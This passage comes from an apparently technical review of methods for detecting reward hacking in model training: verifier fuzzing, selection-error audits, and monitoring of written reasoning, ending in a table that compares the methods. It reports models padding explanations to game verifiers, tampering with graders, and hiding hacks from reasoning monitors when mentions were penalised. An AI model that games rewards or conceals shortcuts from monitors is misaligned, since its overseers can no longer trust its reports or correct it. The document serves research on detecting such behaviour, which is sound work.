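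Existing software gave less clear-cut results. The widely used checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, all of which contained the right value in a sentence but not as a marked final answer. This is a gap only if the task requires a marked final answer. Another tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it couldn't parse any of them. A low rate of accepted errors can therefore mean that the verifier didn't check the outputs at all.

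Fuzzing finds only the kinds of wrong answer that its generator produces. Another approach is to test the verifier on answers from the model that is about to be trained. Before training, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed extra ones. Tasks with higher counts tended to give more reward to such programs later, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean the tasks ranked in exactly the same order). Using the same extra tests before and after training may explain part of this correlation, since a faulty test would inflate both counts. The count helped predict where errors would earn reward, but not how much harm they would do.

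Arunkumar and colleagues come closer to predicting harm by testing whether the verifier ranks answers correctly. They take pairs of explanations with different true scores and calculate the selection error, which is how often the verifier prefers the worse one. A tie counts as half an error. The researchers deliberately wrote some explanations to be accurate, some to be incomplete and some to be padded with irrelevant features, so the audit doesn't involve training or running a model.

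The earlier policy blocks emails that contain credentials and go to a public website. An explanation that names both features has a true score of 1, a second that names only the credentials scores 0.67, and a third that names all ten features scores 0.33. A verifier that checks sufficiency correctly ranks the first above the second, but it ties the first with the third and ranks the third above the second. These pairs contribute 0, 0.5 and 1 to the selection error, respectively.

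| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the right decision | 0.504 | The reward reached its maximum and learning nearly stopped |
| Sufficiency of the named features | 0.208 | The model padded its explanations |
| The true score, with 15% of features misread | 0.143 | Explanations got worse without padding |
| Recall, without precision | 0.132 | The model padded its explanations |
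| The true score, with related features treated as one | 0.030 to 0.048 | Little or no harm |
| The true score, from a policy with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 | Little or no harm |

A verifier that checks only the decision does no better than chance at telling accurate explanations from inaccurate ones, because both usually state the same decision. The verifiers with low selection errors did little damage, but selection error alone doesn't predict the kind of damage. The recall check and the verifier that misread features had similar selection errors, yet only the recall check led to padding. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore also record whether a verifier scores answers too high or too low on average, and run a short trial to see how often the reward reaches its maximum. These measurements predicted the kind of outcome in repeated experiments, but not its size.

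Measuring selection error requires true scores. A program can compute these for access policies but for very few other tasks, so people would have to rank the pairs for the rest. The audit is also only as accurate as the standard it uses. Leaving out one rule changed the policy's decision on 10% of all possible requests, and a tester who had only the outdated policy would not have noticed.

### Written reasoning as evidence

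A model's reasoning before it answers can reveal things that the answer doesn't, such as whether the model has noticed which requirements the verifier doesn't check. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used a second language model to check an agent's reasoning for signs of exploits. According to Wang and colleagues, this worked better than looking only at the outcome, but the reasoning became less informative when the monitor's verdict was part of the reward.

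Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest that reading a model's reasoning works best on exploits that take some thought. A 72-billion-parameter model used as the reader often failed to notice when the monitored model copied an answer given directly in the prompt. It did better when the prompt gave the answer as a calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12, because the monitored model had to work through the calculation in writing. Measuring how early the reasoning earns the reward works best on exploits that take very little thought, so the two methods may complement each other.

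Reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut is weak evidence that the model didn't take one, particularly if training has penalised such mentions. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run that penalised them and wasn't used for any product. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

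### Matching methods to the two kinds of hacking

For comparison, the table includes the main checks for tampering. Fuzzing and selection error find a gap before a model uses it, while the other methods look for signs that a model has cheated.

| Method | Tampering | Gap exploitation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing grading files | Yes | No | Misses tampering that leaves those files unchanged |
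| Rescoring with a clean verifier | Yes | No | Submitted code can attack the clean copy too |
| Planting an exploit | If the bait is the grader | If the bait is a gap | Misses every other exploit |
| Invariance test | No | Yes | Catches only reliance on the changed feature |
| Stricter verifier or hidden tests | Yes | Yes | Has errors of its own, and doesn't show which kind of hacking occurred |
| Auditing accepted answers | Yes | Yes | Misses rare errors |
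| Measuring reasoning effort | Untested | Yes | Assumes that cheating is easier than solving the task |
| Fuzzing the verifier | No | Yes, before training | Finds only the kinds of error it generates |
| Measuring selection error | No | Yes, before training | Needs true scores or human rankings |
| Reading the written reasoning | Yes | Yes | The model may not mention what it did |
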